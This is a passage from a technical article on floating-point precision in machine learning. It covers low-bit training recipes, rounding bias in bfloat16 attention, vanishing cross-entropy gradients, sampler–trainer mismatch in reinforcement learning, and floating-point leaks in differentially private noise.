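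The improved recipe still needs some layers at higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer they normally quantize, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of stable recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens. The GPT-OSS result comes from a much shorter run, so it is weak evidence about full-scale training.

These recipes are designed to round gradients without a consistent bias. NVIDIA's original recipe uses stochastic rounding, and Agrusa and colleagues replace it with a method that combines random rotations with rescaling and has smaller errors. *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in November 2026, explains that each update averages over many tokens, so random errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias can compound. The lab's Inkling 2 Small model uses 4-bit arithmetic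 for the forward pass through its expert layers and 8-bit for the backward pass. In the lab's largest jobs, this made pretraining 8% faster than using 8 bits throughout.

A float32 main copy of the weights prevents stalls, but it can make 4-bit weights oscillate. In FP4, 2 and 3 are neighboring values, so when a scaled main weight drifts between 2.49 and 2.51, the 4-bit weight jumps between 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues add up how far each main weight and its 4-bit version move over 200 steps. If the 4-bit weight has moved more than four times as far, they reset the main weight to the current 4-bit value. With this correction, the 4-bit run needed 5% more steps than bfloat16 to reach a target loss, compared with 20% more without it.

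### A biased sum in attention

Some training failures have a precise numerical cause. Users had reported for over two years that GPT-2 training could suddenly fail in bfloat16 with flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, replayed one failing run with the same data in the same order and traced the cause:

1. Before taking exponentials, softmax subtracts the largest score from every score. If several tokens tie for the largest, each gets a weight of exactly 1 before normalization.
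2. Attention then adds the tokens' values using these weights. In one coordinate the values were mostly negative. The sum of two bfloat16 numbers of similar size often lies exactly halfway between two others. Ties normally round in both directions, but small negative terms from other tokens pushed these sums just past halfway. For example, −4.70399 became −4.71875.
3. In the backward pass, a gradient that was also negative multiplied this error, so the result was usually positive. The resulting errors in the weight updates pointed in similar directions at different steps. They accumulated until the loss exploded.

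Computing that sum in float32 prevented the failure. Subtracting a different number when scores tie also prevented it. This change keeps every weight below 1 and does not alter softmax in real arithmetic, and with it a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion. The experiments covered only GPT-2 models, so other bfloat16 failures may have other causes.

### A gradient that rounds to zero

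Suppose the correct answer's logit exceeds the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials by a margin m. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e^(−m)). Once e^(−m) falls below the unit roundoff, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1 and the computed loss is zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the threshold as a margin of 5.5 in bfloat16, 16.6 in float32 and 36.7 in float64. The gradient for the correct logit also becomes zero, but the gradients for the wrong logits do not.

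*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) linked this fault to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and generalizes much later. After memorization, the gradient mostly enlarged the logits, which lowered the loss without changing any answers and pushed the margins towards the point where the fault begins. On modular addition without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), the network stopped improving on test examples when the fault began, which happened later in float64 than in float32. Deliberately setting the same gradients to zero had a similar effect, which is good evidence that the fault caused the stall.

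Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, while Barron and colleagues kept softmax and changed how the software computes it. The gradient for the correct logit, 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, equals −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) in real arithmetic, but the second form avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

The rewritten formula also removed spikes in the loss. With the standard formula, gradients vanish while the margins are past the cliff, so Adam's average of squared gradients decays. When an example's margin falls back, its gradient returns, and Adam divides it by a tiny number and takes a huge step. In one task, a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while training with the rewritten formula reached 85%. These experiments used small networks, so they do not show how often the fault affects large language models.

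Some failures in low-precision runs have causes other than numerical errors. When Nemotron 3 Ultra's training diverged, NVIDIA switched all the model's tensors to bfloat16, and training diverged in a similar way.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by generating answers, scoring them and making the better ones more probable. A basic policy-gradient method estimates the average of

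A(y) × ∇ ln π(y),

where A(y) is the score of answer y, π(y) is its probability under the model, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The method assumes that the answers come from π itself, which researchers call being on-policy.

Large systems usually generate answers with a fast serving engine and compute gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but their kernels can round differently, for the same reasons that a deployed model's output can vary between runs. The answers therefore come from a distribution, μ, that differs slightly from the one the training software computes.

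Suppose two possible answers each score 1, and one weight controls the difference between their logits. The trainer gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The gradient of ln π is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the average is zero, as it should be. If the sampler chooses the first answer 52% of the time, the average becomes 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02. Training then favours the first answer even though both score the same. Subtracting the average score from both scores would fix this case, but not every case.

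Importance weighting removes the bias by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). In the example, the ratios are 0.5/0.52 and 0.5/0.48, and the average returns to zero. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the two engines differ by 0.1% per token in the same direction, the ratio for a 5,000-token answer is about 148. A few answers can then dominate the update and make it noisy. Capping the ratio limits the noise but brings back some of the bias.

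*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes switching from bfloat16 to float16. Float16's rounding errors are one eighth as large, but its range is narrower. Qiu and Yao note that small gradients often underflow in float16, so training needs loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients.

Thinking Machines Lab takes almost the opposite approach, configuring the arithmetic for Inkling 2 Small the same way from the start of pretraining to the last reinforcement-learning sample, with a 4-bit forward pass. The mismatch would be zero at any precision if both engines performed identical operations in the same order. Sharing formats doesn't guarantee this, because the engines can still add in different orders. Float16 reduces the resulting numerical differences, and batch-invariant kernels on both sides could remove them.

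### Privacy noise that leaks

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomized method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(result in S with the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S with the second).

The standard way to publish a count privately is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). One person changes the count by at most 1, so the density at any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This proof assumes that the noise is continuous.

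Floating-point noise has the same gaps that led to Voráček and Hein's false smoothing certificates. Suppose the true count is either 0 or 1, and the published result is close to 0.1. If the count is 1, adding noise can produce only one in eight of the float64 numbers near 0.1. If the count is 0, the result is the noise itself and can fall between those values. A result between them proves that the count is 0. Its probability is positive for one dataset and zero for the other, so no finite ε satisfies the definition.

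Mironov first described this weakness in 2012, according to *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025). *Are We There Yet?* (2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise, which private training of neural networks commonly uses. That attack sometimes gives false positives but still had a significant success rate.

Discrete noise fixes this problem. For a count, the software can draw a whole number k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|) and add it to the true count. With a published result of 10, the noise was 3 if the true count was 7 and 2 if it was 8. The two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly e^ε, and adding whole numbers causes no rounding. The software must also sample k exactly, or the error moves to the noise generator.

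Google's privacy library also samples discrete noise for results that are not whole numbers, and it rounds to a fixed step. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) notes that users must choose the step in advance and that the method does not extend easily to some other privacy mechanisms. Its alternative, interval refining, is designed to work for any mechanism in floating point and to return the result of adding exact noise and then rounding once. That rounding does not weaken privacy because it uses only the result that is already private.
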